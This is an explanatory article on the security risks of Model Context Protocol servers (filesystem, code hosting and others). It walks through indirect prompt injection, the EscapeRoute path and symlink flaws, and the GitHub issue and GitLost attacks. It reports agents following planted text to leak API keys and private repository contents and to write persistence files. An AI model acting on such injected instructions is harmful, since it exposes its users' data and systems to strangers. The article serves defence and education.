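# Security risks of common MCP server types: filesystem, code hosting, collaboration, cloud storage, database, email and browser automation

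## What an MCP server is and why connecting one creates risk

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting language models to outside data and software. A language model on its own takes in text and produces text, so it needs another program to read a file, query a database or send an email. An MCP server is such a program, and it provides the model with a set of tools that each perform one kind of operation. David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers created the protocol at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, and Anthropic published it as an open-source project in November 2024.

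Before MCP, developers wrote a separate connector for each pairing of model and data source. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025), a survey of MCP security, calls this the M × N problem, because M models and N sources need up to M × N connectors. With MCP, each model and data source has to support the protocol only once. Users can then combine services as they like, often in combinations that nobody has examined for security.

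### One request, step by step

The host is the application in which the model runs, such as the chat program Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code. For each server, the host creates one client, a component that maintains the connection. "Server" refers to the program, not a machine, according to the architecture overview on the Model Context Protocol site. A local server runs on the user's own computer, while a remote one runs on the provider's computers and usually has many clients. In the first working version, Claude Desktop started each server as a process on the same machine, as software developer Simon Willison described on launch day in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024).

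Suppose a user has connected a chat program to a server for GitHub, the site where programmers store and discuss code, and asks which bug reports came in this week. The client has already requested the server's list of tools, which gives each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a schema of the arguments it accepts. The host merges the lists from all connected servers and gives the result to the model along with the user's question.

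The model now picks a tool by producing structured text with the tool's name and arguments, such as the name of a repository. The model has no connection of its own to GitHub, so the host intercepts this text, may show it to the user for approval, and passes it through the client to the server.

The server then acts with its own credentials. To read a private repository, it needs an access token, which lets it act as the user within the limits of the token's scope. In the Model Context Protocol project's sample configuration for its servers, the user puts a personal GitHub token into the host's settings, and the server receives it when it starts. GitHub checks the token, but it cannot check whether the user wanted the request, the model made it by mistake or a stranger suggested it.

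Finally, the result returns to the host, which adds it to the conversation. The model reads it with the rest of the conversation and either answers the user or calls another tool in response to what it read. A model that chooses and calls tools over several steps like this is called an agent.

A person can interrupt this sequence only before the call. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the specification of 28 July 2026, describes tools as "model-controlled" and states that a human should be able to deny a call. Hosts should also show the user a call's arguments before sending it, so that private data does not leave unseen. In a technical standard "should" marks a recommendation, so a developer can build a host that never asks for approval and still claim to follow the protocol. The specification is stricter about servers, which must validate inputs, control access, limit the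 rate of calls and sanitise outputs. Gaire and colleagues describe human approval as the main defence against harmful actions by agents, and often the only one. But the maintainers wrote on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog in March that developers of autonomous agents treat confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxing, which limits what a program can reach.

Another Model Context Protocol page, on architecture, includes the design principle that a server should neither read the whole conversation nor see into other servers. This protects one server from another, but the results from all of them still enter the model's context, and the model can copy text from one server's result into a call to another. The July 2026 revision did not change this. It removed sessions from the protocol, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), but the conversation still accumulates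 in the host. Security researchers use "session" to mean this conversation and the tools available to the agent in it.

### The first servers

Anthropic's announcement named ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub, Git, Postgres and Puppeteer. By late December 2024 the project's collection had grown to nineteen reference servers, according to a copy of its README in Ecosyste.ms' *Model Context Protocol Servers*.

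| Area | Reference servers and what they could do |
|---|---|
| Files and code | Filesystem: file operations with configurable access limits. Git: read, search and change repositories. GitHub: manage repositories and the files in them. GitLab: manage projects on a similar service. |
| Collaboration and storage | Slack: manage channels and send messages. Google Drive: search and open files. |
| Databases | PostgreSQL: read-only access and inspection of the schema. SQLite: queries and business analysis. |
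| Web | Puppeteer: operate a browser and extract page content. Fetch: retrieve a web page and convert it for the model. Brave Search: web and local search. |
| Other services | Sentry: retrieve and analyse software error reports. Google Maps: places and directions. AWS KB Retrieval: search an Amazon knowledge base. EverArt: generate images. |
| Utilities | Memory: store facts in a persistent knowledge graph. Sequential Thinking: work through a problem in steps. Time: convert time zones. Everything: test the protocol's features. |

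The set contained no email server, but from the start it included most of the other types whose risks later became public. The README promised "secure, controlled access" to tools and data. It warned that community servers were "untested" and used at the reader's own risk, but gave no such warning about the reference servers.

By April 2026, the project had archived thirteen of its reference servers, including those for GitHub, Google Drive, PostgreSQL, Puppeteer and Slack, and seven remained. Its README now warned that the whole collection consisted of educational examples, not production-ready software. Archiving a server does not remove it from the computers of people who already installed it.

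### Why a model obeys text it should only read

Older software has a well-understood way of keeping data apart from instructions. A database takes commands in a language called SQL, and a careless program builds a command by pasting a visitor's input into it. If the input contains SQL, it can change the command. This is called SQL injection, and developers can prevent it with parameterised queries, which give the database the command and the input separately so that it treats whatever the visitor types as a value.

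Language models do not enforce a separation between instructions and data. The host's instructions, the tool descriptions, the user's question and the results of tool calls reach the model as a single sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words), which the model continues by predicting what comes next. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruitment system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve the application. The system's designers regarded the CV as data, but the model receives it as the same kind of text as the request to score it.

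This attack is called indirect prompt injection. Someone places instructions in content that an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if the user had given them. The attacker needs access only to something the agent will read, not to the agent itself. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, 2023) demonstrated the attack against Microsoft's Bing chat almost two years before MCP existed, and argued that applications of this kind "blur the line between data and instructions". It also showed that injected text could control whether and how an application called other services, and MCP gives agents many more services to call.

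Developers can make injections less likely to succeed by training models to prioritize the user's instructions, marking outside content as data, and running detectors that look for suspicious phrases. David C regards all of these as attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that lacks one. He warns particularly against blocking known phrases, because an attacker can reword a request in endless ways. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, similarly criticizes products that claim to stop 95% of attacks, since that would be a failing grade in web security, where the attacker can try again. Neither author proves that the problem is insoluble, but David C writes that prompt injection may well never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be. Anyone deciding what to connect therefore has enough reason to plan for some injections succeeding.

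David C compares the model to a confused deputy, an old computer security term for a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. In the GitHub example, the stranger who files a bug report has no right to read the user's private code, but the server's token does grant that right, and the model can be tricked into using it. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy by making it check whom it is acting for. Because a model cannot make that check reliably, David C calls it "inherently confusable" and recommends fixed limits outside the model. He cites a rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. Under this rule, an agent that reads mail from strangers would have only the tools one would give a stranger.

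Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* uses "confused deputy" for a narrower case that doesn't involve tricking the model. Some MCP servers act as proxies, using one fixed identity with an outside service for all their clients. Once a user has approved that identity, the service may skip its consent screen the next time. An attacker who registers their own client and persuades the user to click a link can then gain access under the earlier approval. The proxy can prevent this by asking the user for consent separately for each client.

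### How private data gets out

An injected instruction does the most obvious damage when it leads to exfiltration, which means moving private data to where an attacker can read it. Any tool that requests a web address can inconspicuously send data out in the address itself, and so can a link that the user clicks or an image that the host loads.

In June 2025 Willison called the three conditions for such a theft the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. If an agent has all three in one session, anyone who can write some of the content it reads can attack it.

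A hypothetical travel agency connects its AI assistant to three MCP servers, one for a folder of customer feedback, one for the booking database and one that operates a browser. An employee asks for a summary of the week's feedback. One form contains a complaint about a hotel, followed by instructions for AI assistants to look up recent customers' passport numbers and enter them on a certain website, supposedly as part of a quality check. If the model complies, the database server uses the agency's credentials to retrieve the records, and the browser server submits them to the website. Every server has worked as its developer intended, and the form's author never had access to any of them.

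The passport numbers would stay in the agency if the agent had no browser or other way to send data out, and there would be little worth taking without the database. But the trifecta only tests for the risk of data theft. An agent that lacks one of the three elements can still do harm. If it has write access to the bookings, for example, the same feedback form could lead the model to cancel them.

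Willison observes that vendors usually fixed the flaws behind attacks on their own products quickly, mostly by blocking the route through which data could leave. With MCP, the user assembles the combination, and no vendor can block every route. MCP was designed for combining servers from the start. The launch version of Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* includes a diagram of one host connected to a server for files and Git, a database server and a server for outside services. However, a single server can be enough, as an attack through public GitHub issues showed in 2025. Tools built into the host can also form part of the combination. The protocol's maintainers point out that a single injected instruction can be enough to make an agent with unrestricted command-line access exfiltrate data, wherever that access came from.

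### Three sources of harm

Injection caused only some of the known incidents. In others, the server's developer made an ordinary programming mistake, or the server was malicious from the start. Each of these causes needs a different remedy.

Programming mistakes are the most familiar source of risk. PortSwigger's *MCP server vulnerabilities*, a training course from a maker of security-testing software, treats an MCP server as a web API that accepts requests from any client able to send them and can have the same faults as any other API. A file server may accept a crafted path that leads outside the permitted directory (path traversal). A server that fetches web addresses may fetch an internal one that the attacker could not reach directly (server-side request forgery, or SSRF). Some mistakes are specific to MCP, such as hiding a tool from certain users without preventing them from calling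 it. A CVE number is a public identifier for one such vulnerability. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates its severity from 0 to 10, and versions 3.1 and 4.0 are both in use.

The developer can fix a mistake of this kind, and users are safe from it once they update. An injection attack can also exploit the mistake, because the model writes the arguments for each call. A hidden instruction in a document may lead the model to supply the path or query that triggers the fault, even on a server that no outsider can contact.

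Updating a server will not fix the problem when the server works correctly but the content it delivers is hostile. An email server, for example, has to deliver the messages people send. The specification requires servers to sanitise outputs, but a filter that removed every sentence a model might read as an instruction would also remove much normal correspondence. Protection has to come from the host, which can restrict what the model does after reading such text, or from the user, who can choose not to connect one of the other servers.

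A malicious server can do harm without a mistake or a planted document. If it is local, it runs with the same privileges as the host's client, and unless something confines it, it can copy files as soon as it starts, before the model has called any tool. It can also manipulate the model by hiding instructions in its tool descriptions, which enter the context along with the user's question. This technique is known as tool poisoning. Gaire and colleagues also describe servers that are harmless at first and change after installation, and attackers who tamper with the installers or updates of honest developers. Approval prompts offer limited protection because they show the requested call, not what the server's code does. The important decision is whether to install the server, and according to the protocol's maintainers, most clients treat installation as the sign of trust.

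### Four questions to ask of a server

Types of server differ in their exposure to these harms, mostly because they differ in whose text they bring in, what private data they can reach, what they can change, and where they can send data. The comparison below describes typical servers with ordinary permissions.

| Type | Whose text comes in | Private data within reach | What it can change | Where it can send data |
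|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filesystem | Authors of downloaded or shared files | Everything in the permitted directories | Those files | Usually nowhere directly |
| Code hosting | Anyone who can file an issue or propose a change | Private repositories | Code, issues, settings | Public repositories and comments |
| Collaboration | Colleagues, guests, sometimes customers | Private channels and documents | Messages and documents | Any channel or page that others can read |
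| Cloud storage | Anyone who can share a file with the user | Stored documents | Files and sharing settings | Shared files and folders |
| Database | Anyone whose input ends up in a record | Every table open to the account | Records, unless access is read-only | Tables that other people can read |
| Email | Anyone who knows the address | The mailbox, including password resets | Messages and mail rules | Any email address |
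| Browser automation | The author of any page it opens | Sites where the user is logged in | Whatever the user can change on those sites | Any website |

Configuration can change a row considerably. The reference server for Google Drive could only search and open files, so its third and fourth answers were much shorter than those in the table. The scope of the access token also matters. *Security Best Practices* recommends starting with a minimal scope and requesting more when an operation first requires it, since a stolen token with broad permissions gives access to everything at once. Two cautious choices can also be risky in combination. A filesystem server has almost no way to send data out on its own, and a browser without any logins has little private data to lose, but an agent with both can read a local document and type it into a web page.

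## Filesystem servers: directory limits that did not hold

A filesystem server gives an agent access to files on the user's disk. According to Glama's *Filesystem MCP Server*, a copy of the reference version's README, nine of its thirteen tools list, search or read. The other four create directories and write, edit or move files. The server runs with the user's privileges, so the operating system would let it open almost anything the user can. To limit this access, the user lists the allowed directories at start-up, and the server refuses any path outside them.

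A few lines of the server's own code, rather than the operating system, enforce this list. They give no protection if the code is wrong or the user has listed too much. Even so, people treated the list as a container. The project's repository page advertises "secure file operations", and a course page from VIPS, an engineering school, tells students that the server "cannot escape to arbitrary paths". The list in force can also differ from the one the user typed, because hosts that support a feature called roots send the server a list of their own, which replaces the user's entirely.

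### The audit of spring 2025

In *MCP Safety Audit*, Radosevich and Halloran (2025) tested what agents with access to a filesystem server would do when a request or a document contained instructions to harm the agents' own user. Both worked at Leidos, a US defence contractor. They used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They also connected Claude to the reference servers for Slack and for protocol testing, and to Chroma, a database that retrieves documents by topic.

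In the simplest trials, Radosevich and Halloran typed the harmful requests themselves. They asked Claude to add a line to the start-up file that a command shell reads whenever the user opens a terminal. The line would have let anyone who could reach the machine over the network control it. Claude decoded and refused a disguised version of the request, but when the request was in plain text, it noted the risk and edited the file anyway. Claude also refused one request to let a stranger log in remotely with their own key, but carried out another. Llama refused only when the request contained openly hostile words such as "steal" or "backdoor". Radosevich and Halloran conclude that a single refusal gives a false sense of security, because a small change of wording can reverse it.

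These requests needed someone at the user's keyboard, so the authors also designed an attack that does not, called retrieval-agent deception. The attacker publishes a document on a particular topic, the user downloads it and adds it to a searchable collection, and the agent retrieves it when the user asks about that topic. In one demonstration, the document praised the filesystem server and claimed it automatically sent certain API keys (credentials for online services) to a named person over Slack. Claude took this for a monitoring feature and used the testing server to read the OpenAI and Hugging Face keys from the program's settings. It then sent them over Slack, where a notification exposed them to the whole company. In a second demonstration, Claude followed a similar document and used the filesystem server to add the attacker's key to the list of keys accepted for login.

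The demonstrations prove that the attack is possible, but the paper gives no success rates. In both demonstrations, the user had told Claude to carry out whatever actions the search returned, which few careful users would do. Newer models have replaced the two that the paper tested, so the refusals and failures it reports do not describe current models.

The paper's finding about configuration has held up better. Its setup gave the server access to the user's entire home directory, which contains the shell's start-up file and the list of login keys. The attacks on files all stayed within that directory, so even a flawless path check would not have stopped them.

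Radosevich and Halloran also built McpSafetyScanner, in which several agents examine a server configuration and write a report in under a minute. The scanner found the attack routes they had just used. It recommended restricting the directories open to the writing tools, monitoring changes to critical files and keeping secrets out of environment variables, from which Claude had read the keys. The paper shows reports only for their own set of servers, so it gives little evidence of how many flaws the scanner would miss elsewhere.

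### EscapeRoute: an error in comparing names

The reference server's path check was also faulty. *EscapeRoute*, by Elad Beber, a researcher at the security company Cymulate, described two ways to bypass it. Beber found and reported both on 30 March 2025, shortly before the audit appeared. Anthropic acknowledged the report on 1 May and released a fix on 1 July.

The simpler flaw, CVE-2025-53110, is a case of path traversal. The server tested whether the text of the requested path began with the text of an allowed path. Suppose that the user has allowed only `/private/tmp/allow_dir`:

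| Requested path | Begins with the allowed text? | Lies inside the allowed directory? | Decision of the old server |
|---|---|---|---|
| `/private/tmp/allow_dir/notes.txt` | Yes | Yes | Accept, correctly |
| `/private/tmp/allow_dir_sensitive_credentials/keys.txt` | Yes | No | Accept, wrongly |

A path is a series of names separated by slashes. In the second path, the third name is `allow_dir_sensitive_credentials`, a different directory whose name starts with the same nine characters. Comparing the paths name by name catches this difference, which a plain-text comparison misses because it ignores where each name ends.

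On its own, this flaw exposed only neighbouring directories whose names began with the allowed directory's name. These are fairly common, since people give backups and private copies names like `project-old` and `project-private`. A community server written in Go, which Glama also hosts, avoids the mistake by adding a slash to the end of each allowed path, and its code includes a comment that `/tmp/foo` should not match `/tmp/foobar`.

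### EscapeRoute: an error handler that undid the check

CVE-2025-53109 involves symbolic links, which are directory entries that point to another file or directory. Most programs follow these links automatically, so a link inside an allowed directory can lead to a file outside it. Snyk's *Safe Path Handling* singles out shared environments and temporary directories as dangerous because an attacker may be able to create a link there without wider access.

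The reference server did check for such links. It used the operating system to find the real location behind the requested path and raised an error if that location was not allowed, but it handled that error incorrectly.

A file that does not exist yet has no real location, so looking up its location fails whenever an agent wants to create a file. The developers had written an error handler for this case that checked the parent directory instead and, if that was allowed, let the operation go ahead. But the handler caught every error in that part of the code, including the one raised when a link led outside the allowed directories. In that case, the handler checked the directory containing the link, found it acceptable and returned the original path. The server then opened that path, and the operating system followed the link to its forbidden target.

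Beber combined the two flaws. Using an account with few privileges, Beber created a directory whose name began like the allowed one's and placed in it a link to the system file that determines who may act as administrator. Beber then asked Claude, running on behalf of a more privileged user, to read the file, and the server returned its contents. After reading the file, Claude noticed that it had used a directory missing from its official list and suggested that this might be a security vulnerability.

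A planted instruction is not enough to exploit this second flaw, because none of the thirteen tools can create the symbolic link it requires. The link has to come from an account on the same machine, another tool such as a command line, or an archive or repository that already contains one. GCVE's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025), an entry in a vulnerability database, reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had recorded no exploitation when the flaw became public on 2 July 2025, though that was too early to mean much. In October 2026, the entry's estimate from EPSS, a statistical model, was about a 0.8% chance that attackers would exploit the flaw within thirty days.

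### The repair and the correct order

Both flaws disappear if the server first works out where a path really leads and only then decides whether to allow it:

1. Find the real location of the allowed directory, following any links in its own path.
2. Add the requested path to it, remove every "go up one level" segment, and follow every link. The result is the real location of the file.
3. Test whether this location lies inside the allowed directory, comparing whole names.
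4. Open the location that passed the test, not the path that the caller supplied.

The order matters because the path of a link to a password file looks like any other in the allowed directory. Step 2 replaces that path with the password file's own location, which step 3 rejects. For a new file, the server can resolve and test the parent directory, but only after confirming that nothing exists at the requested path.

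Developers who write servers in Python can use a ready-made function for this, described in Model Context Protocol's *path_security*, part of the documentation for the official Python toolkit. The function resolves both the base directory and the joined path before checking that the path is inside the directory. It also rejects any absolute path from the caller, because Python discards the base directory when a program joins an absolute path to it.

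The maintainers fixed the reference server in version 2025.7.1. Miggo's *CVE-2025-53110*, an entry in a security company's database, describes a new function that looks for the separator after the allowed directory's name. PyPI's *fsguard-mcp*, written by the developer of a rival server, criticizes the fix as another text comparison added to a single function. This design criticism has some merit because the author of a new tool can forget to call the function. However, a text comparison is correct when both paths are fully resolved and the comparison includes the separator.

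Version numbers need care because the package has used two numbering schemes. GitLab's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) lists versions up to 0.6.2, and those from 2025.1.14 until the fix, as affected. GCVE puts the boundary in the older series at 0.6.4 and GitLab's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) puts it at 0.6.3, but both list 2025.7.1 as safe. Published severity scores for the two flaws range from 7.3 to 9.6, and the symbolic-link flaw has two different scores.

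### From writing a file to running code

Files are easier for an attacker to target than a stranger's database, where the attacker must first find out what the tables contain. Operating systems and popular programs keep login keys, cloud credentials and browser data in standard places, so an attacker can name the right file in an injected instruction without having seen the machine. If a file is not in its usual place, the search tool can find it.

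Write access is worse, because a computer treats some files as instructions. The reference server has no tool for running programs, and it doesn't need one if the agent can write to a file that another program will later execute:

- A command shell runs the contents of its start-up file whenever the user opens a terminal. Claude edited this file in the 2025 audit.
- A remote-login service admits anyone whose key appears in the user's list. A new entry runs no code by itself, but it lets the attacker log in and run anything the user could.
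- On macOS, small files called launch agents name programs to start when the user logs in. Beber had Claude write one through a symbolic link, and the Calculator program opened at the next login.
- Scheduled tasks and the settings that determine which code libraries a program loads offer similar routes, as Beber points out.

In most of these cases, the file has no effect until the user next logs in or opens a terminal window. The user may have closed the conversation by then, but that does not remove the file. A host that asks for approval shows a request to edit a file, which looks much like any other edit. The user would have to know what that file does to have a reason to refuse.

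Project folders can also contain such files. The README's sample settings for Visual Studio Code give the server access to the entire workspace and suggest the option of storing the MCP configuration in a file there. That file holds the commands the editor uses to start servers. An agent with write access to the workspace could add an attacker's command, and the outcome would then depend on whether the editor asks for confirmation before starting a new server. Build scripts and automated tests carry the same risk because developers run them routinely. A Git server in the same session provides another way to execute code, which is covered under code-hosting servers.

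### What an updated server still allows

Version 2025.7.1 does not protect against retrieval-agent deception, because a server that works correctly still returns a poisoned document in full. *connect local servers*, an unofficial copy of the protocol's set-up guide, uses the Desktop and Downloads folders as its example of what to allow. Documents from strangers arrive in Downloads, so a user who copies the example gives the agent both untrusted content and private files through one server. These are two of the three parts of the lethal trifecta, and the third is a way to send data out.

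The server also cannot distinguish a secret from other text. For example, an agent trying to find out why a program fails to start may read a settings file in the project folder that contains a database password. Once the password is in the conversation, the agent may include it in a later call to another server.

A small gap also remains between checking a file and using it. The server resolves and approves a path, then opens the file a moment later. In between, another program can replace an ordinary directory with a symbolic link. Miggo reports such a race in the unpatched reference server's functions for writing and editing files. The documentation for the Python toolkit describes its link check as "point-in-time" and advises developers to add further protection where other programs may change the files. The developer of fsguard-mcp confirmed the gap with a working attack on that server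 and concluded that only an operating system feature that confines the path while opening the file can close it completely. The attacker must already be able to write inside the allowed directory, so this matters mainly on shared machines and where the agent works alongside untrusted programs.

### The same mistakes in 2026

Snyk's *@modelcontextprotocol/server-filesystem vulnerabilities* lists no known security issues in the repaired reference server. But independent developers have written many other filesystem servers, and several repeated the reference server's early mistakes months after Beber explained them.

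OSV's *GHSA-j893-m93w-jwjw* (2026), a January advisory, covers all versions of fast-filesystem-mcp up to 3.4.0 and gives a score of 7.5. The server checked paths with a function that tidies their text but does not follow symbolic links, so any link inside an allowed directory could lead outside it. On the same day, *CVE-2025-67366* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, described a flaw in sylphxltd's filesystem-mcp 0.5.8. This server checked the path before resolving links rather than after, and the function that read the file then followed the link.

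In April, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7400* (2026) reported a path traversal vulnerability in geekgod382's filesystem-mcp-server 1.0.0. The flaw was in the function that checks whether a path is allowed, which both the read and write tools relied on. An exploit was already public. Version 1.1.0 fixes the flaw.

A tool that works through a whole directory tree may check the starting directory correctly and then follow an unsafe link three levels down. Eve (2026), an automated security researcher, raised this problem in a September post on a mailing list hosted by Openwall and recommended resolving and checking every entry along the way. According to the post, the reference server and two community servers already do so, while a fourth, domdomegg's filesystem-mcp, is not described as confining the agent, which users can learn by reading its description. Eve also puts the reference server at about 2.8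 million downloads a month, so any new mistake in it would spread widely.

The history of fsguard-mcp suggests why these faults recur. Its developer wrote it to avoid the errors of the official servers, but an early version checked that a path was inside the allowed directory before removing the path's "go up one level" segments. All its tests passed on Windows, where the system removes those segments automatically, but on Linux and macOS the same code accepted paths that led outside the directory. The developer found the error before publishing the code, in a security review of the kind that many small projects never have.

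### What raises or lowers the severity

Three choices by the user matter more than which server they choose: whether it can write, how much of the disk it can see, and whether it runs in a container. A container is an isolated environment with its own view of the file system, to which the user adds selected directories. The reference server's README gives settings for running it in Docker, the most common container program, and a flag that makes a directory read-only.

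The container, rather than the server, enforces the limit. If the server's path check fails, the server can reach the container's other files, but not the user's login keys and start-up files, which remain outside. The read-only flag is similarly robust because the operating system rejects writes regardless of the server's code. Neither setting prevents the files in the selected directories from being read.

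The consequences for some typical configurations are as follows.

| Configuration | If the agent obeys a planted instruction | If the path check fails as well |
|---|---|---|
| One project folder, read-only, in a container | It can read the project | It can also read the container's own files |
| One project folder, writable, in a container | It can change the project, including scripts that the developer may later run outside the container | It can also change the container's own files |
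| One project folder, writable, no container | It can do the same to the project | It can reach every file open to the user's account, including start-up files |
| Whole home directory, writable, no container | It can read login keys and plant code that runs later | Little changes, since most of the valuable files were already within reach |

The last row describes the 2025 audit. A correct path check adds almost no protection if the user allows the whole home directory. But when the user allows one folder and runs the server without a container, the check is the only thing protecting the rest of the account. Running the server as an administrator increases the risk in every row without a container, because the server can then change the system itself. Red Hat therefore recommends giving the service minimal privileges in addition to installing the update.

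Tool annotations offer less protection because they do not restrict what a tool can do. The reference server labels each tool as read-only or not, and labels some of the writing tools as destructive, so that a host can decide when to ask for approval. The tool for moving files is not labeled destructive because it does not overwrite existing files, yet it could move a prepared file from Downloads into a folder whose contents run at login. A host that asks for approval only for destructive tools would allow this move without asking.

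Even with no other server in the session, an agent can leak a secret by writing it to a folder that syncs with a shared cloud drive, where everyone with access can soon read it.

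## Code hosting and Git servers: leaked repositories and code execution

A server for a code-hosting site can leak data on its own, whereas a filesystem server usually needs a second tool or a synced folder before an outsider can read what the agent has found. An agent can use the same GitHub connection to read text from strangers, open private code and publish to pages that anyone can read, often with a single access token.

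Many programmers also connect a server for Git, the program that records the history of a project's files on their own computer. GitHub stores online copies of Git projects, called repositories. In the GitHub attacks of 2025 and 2026, private data leaked through a server that worked as its developers intended, but the reference server for Git had bugs that could let an attacker run code on the user's machine.

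### A public issue that opened private repositories

In May 2025 Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner of Invariant Labs, a security company in Zurich, attacked an agent that used GitHub's own MCP server, a different program from the reference server that Anthropic had published. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes the set-up. A test user owned a public repository with a Pacman game and several private repositories with personal information. Claude Desktop, running the model Claude 4 Opus, could reach all of them through the server. The attack went as follows:

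1. The attacker filed an issue, GitHub's name for a bug report or request, on the public repository. Anyone on GitHub could do so.
2. The user asked Claude to look at the repository's open issues.
3. Claude fetched the issues through the server and read the attacker's text among them.
4. Following that text, Claude fetched information from the private repositories. The server's token allowed this because it gave access to those repositories too.
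5. Claude opened a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project's files, on the public repository. The change contained the private information, and anyone could read it.

The pull request revealed the names of private repositories, the user's plan to move to South America and the user's salary.

The issue looked fairly innocent. Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* quotes its complaint that the project's author was not widely recognized and its request to go through the README files (the introductory pages) of all the author's repositories and add a chapter. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* mentions a further line claiming that the author did not care about privacy. Invariant Labs report that many ready-made injection detectors miss the attack. This may be because improving a README is ordinary work for a coding agent. The Invariant Labs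 post gives no success rate, and newer models have since replaced Claude 4 Opus.

### Why GitHub could not simply patch the server

Milanta and Beurer-Kellner called the vulnerability critical but wrote that the server's code had no flaw. They described the problem as architectural, meaning it arises from how the parts of an agent system fit together, and concluded that GitHub could not solve it alone by changing the server.

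Each call in the attack was legitimate by itself, because the user was allowed to read the private repositories and open a pull request on the public one, and each call carried a valid token. Only the host could detect that a stranger's text came just before the request for private data. If GitHub had blocked either call, it would have blocked normal work too. Invariant Labs calls a sequence of permitted calls with a harmful result a "toxic agent flow". It requires neither a poisoned tool description nor a malicious server. Willison recognized it as the lethal trifecta, and in this attack a single server supplied all three parts.

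A server's developers can still do something about an "architectural" problem. DevClass reports a proposal for an optional filter in GitHub's server that would show the agent only text by people with permission to change the repository. The filter would have blocked the attacker's issue, but it would also have blocked most useful bug reports on a public project, since those tend to come from users without that permission.

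Invariant Labs instead proposed a rule on the host's side of the connection that limits an agent to one repository per session. A program between the host and the server compares the repository named in each call with the one named in earlier calls, and blocks the call if they differ. Under this rule, Claude could have read the malicious issue in the Pacman case but not the private repositories. The rule is much more robust than a detector because it does not depend on recognizing hostile text. However, it also blocks legitimate tasks that span two repositories, and a tool that searches a whole account without naming a repository would need a separate rule. Invariant Labs sold the product that enforced this policy, so its post was partly an advertisement, but the reasoning holds for any program that applies the same rule.

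### Could the user have stopped it?

By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call. An attentive user would have had at least two chances to notice the attack, first when Claude asked to read a private repository in response to a question about a public one, and again when it asked to publish a pull request containing the user's salary. DevClass describes the attack as avoidable if developers check and approve what the agent does.

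Milanta and Beurer-Kellner reply that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop monitoring individual actions. They offer no figures, but the habit is understandable, since an agent working through twenty issues may make dozens of calls, nearly all harmless. The dangerous call may differ from the rest only in the name of a repository. If the host remembers approval for a tool rather than for a specific repository, approving a harmless read also permits the harmful one later. DevClass calls the result confirmation fatigue and notes that a prompt protects users only if they check all the details of the action.

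Approval is therefore a useful defence in a short session if the user reads the prompts, but it is unreliable in longer ones. A host could make it more useful by asking only before calls that publish something, since there are far fewer of these and the user can see the text about to be published in the arguments. Approval offers no protection when the agent runs with no user present, as it does in a product GitHub introduced in 2026.

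### GitLost: the same pattern without a user

GitHub Actions runs automated jobs when something happens in a repository, such as a new issue or a code change. In February 2026 GitHub released a preview of Agentic Workflows, which adds an agent to these jobs. A team describes the task in ordinary language in a Markdown file, and a tool converts the file into a GitHub Actions job. The agent, which can run on Claude, GitHub Copilot or another model, then responds to events on its own. It accesses GitHub through the same official MCP server that Invariant Labs had used.

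GitHub had planned for prompt injection. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), published in March, assumes that an agent will try to read and write things it should not and will misuse legitimate channels. GitHub therefore ran the agent in a container with a firewall and kept credentials out of that container. The agent could not write to GitHub directly and could only propose changes, which another stage checked and carried out after the agent had finished.

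Four months later, the security company Noma published a successful attack. *GitLost*, by Noma's research lead Sasi Levi, describes a workflow that started when somebody assigned an issue to someone, read the issue's title and text, and posted a comment in reply. The agent could also read other repositories in the same organization, including private ones. Noma tested the attack on its own repositories.

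The issue resembled a message from a sales executive after a customer meeting. It listed a few follow-up points, including questions about the README of the public repository and that of a private one. The agent answered them all in a public comment. The private README contained little more than a title, but the agent could have published a longer file the same way.

An outsider only needed to be able to open an issue, which took no password or programming skill. In the tested configuration, the workflow started when the issue was assigned. Levi writes that a GitHub automation assigned it, but MCP Directory's *GitLost* reports, based on the public test files, that the researchers assigned it themselves. Outsiders normally cannot assign issues in someone else's repository, so an attacker would have had to wait for the organization to do it. Levi found that other triggers also worked, and a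 workflow that starts as soon as anyone opens an issue would remove the wait.

The attack also shows why advice to treat issues as data is hard to follow. Noma recommended that developers never treat text from users as trusted instructions, but this workflow existed to answer what people wrote in issues, so the agent had to treat the text as a request to some extent. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) quotes a developer who argued that the remedy for SQL injection does not carry over because the input here is supposed to contain instructions. The request for the private README was improper only because of who made it and where the answer would appear.

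### Which defences held

The test files and GitHub's description of its design allow a fairly detailed comparison.

| Defence | What happened in Noma's test |
|---|---|
| Read-only token for the GitHub server | It prevented changes to the private repository, but the attack only needed to read. |
| Separate stage for writing | The agent could post a comment and nothing else. The comment carried the private text. |
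| Checks on outgoing content | They did not stop the comment. GitHub designed them to remove things like passwords and unwanted links, and an ordinary README contains neither. |
| Guardrails against hostile requests | They failed after a change of wording. |
| Filter on whose text the agent may read | It did not stop the issue. The published configuration leaves the filter's level to a variable, so its setting is unclear. |
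| Container, firewall and hidden credentials | The attack did not test them, since it needed no stolen credential and no connection outside GitHub. |

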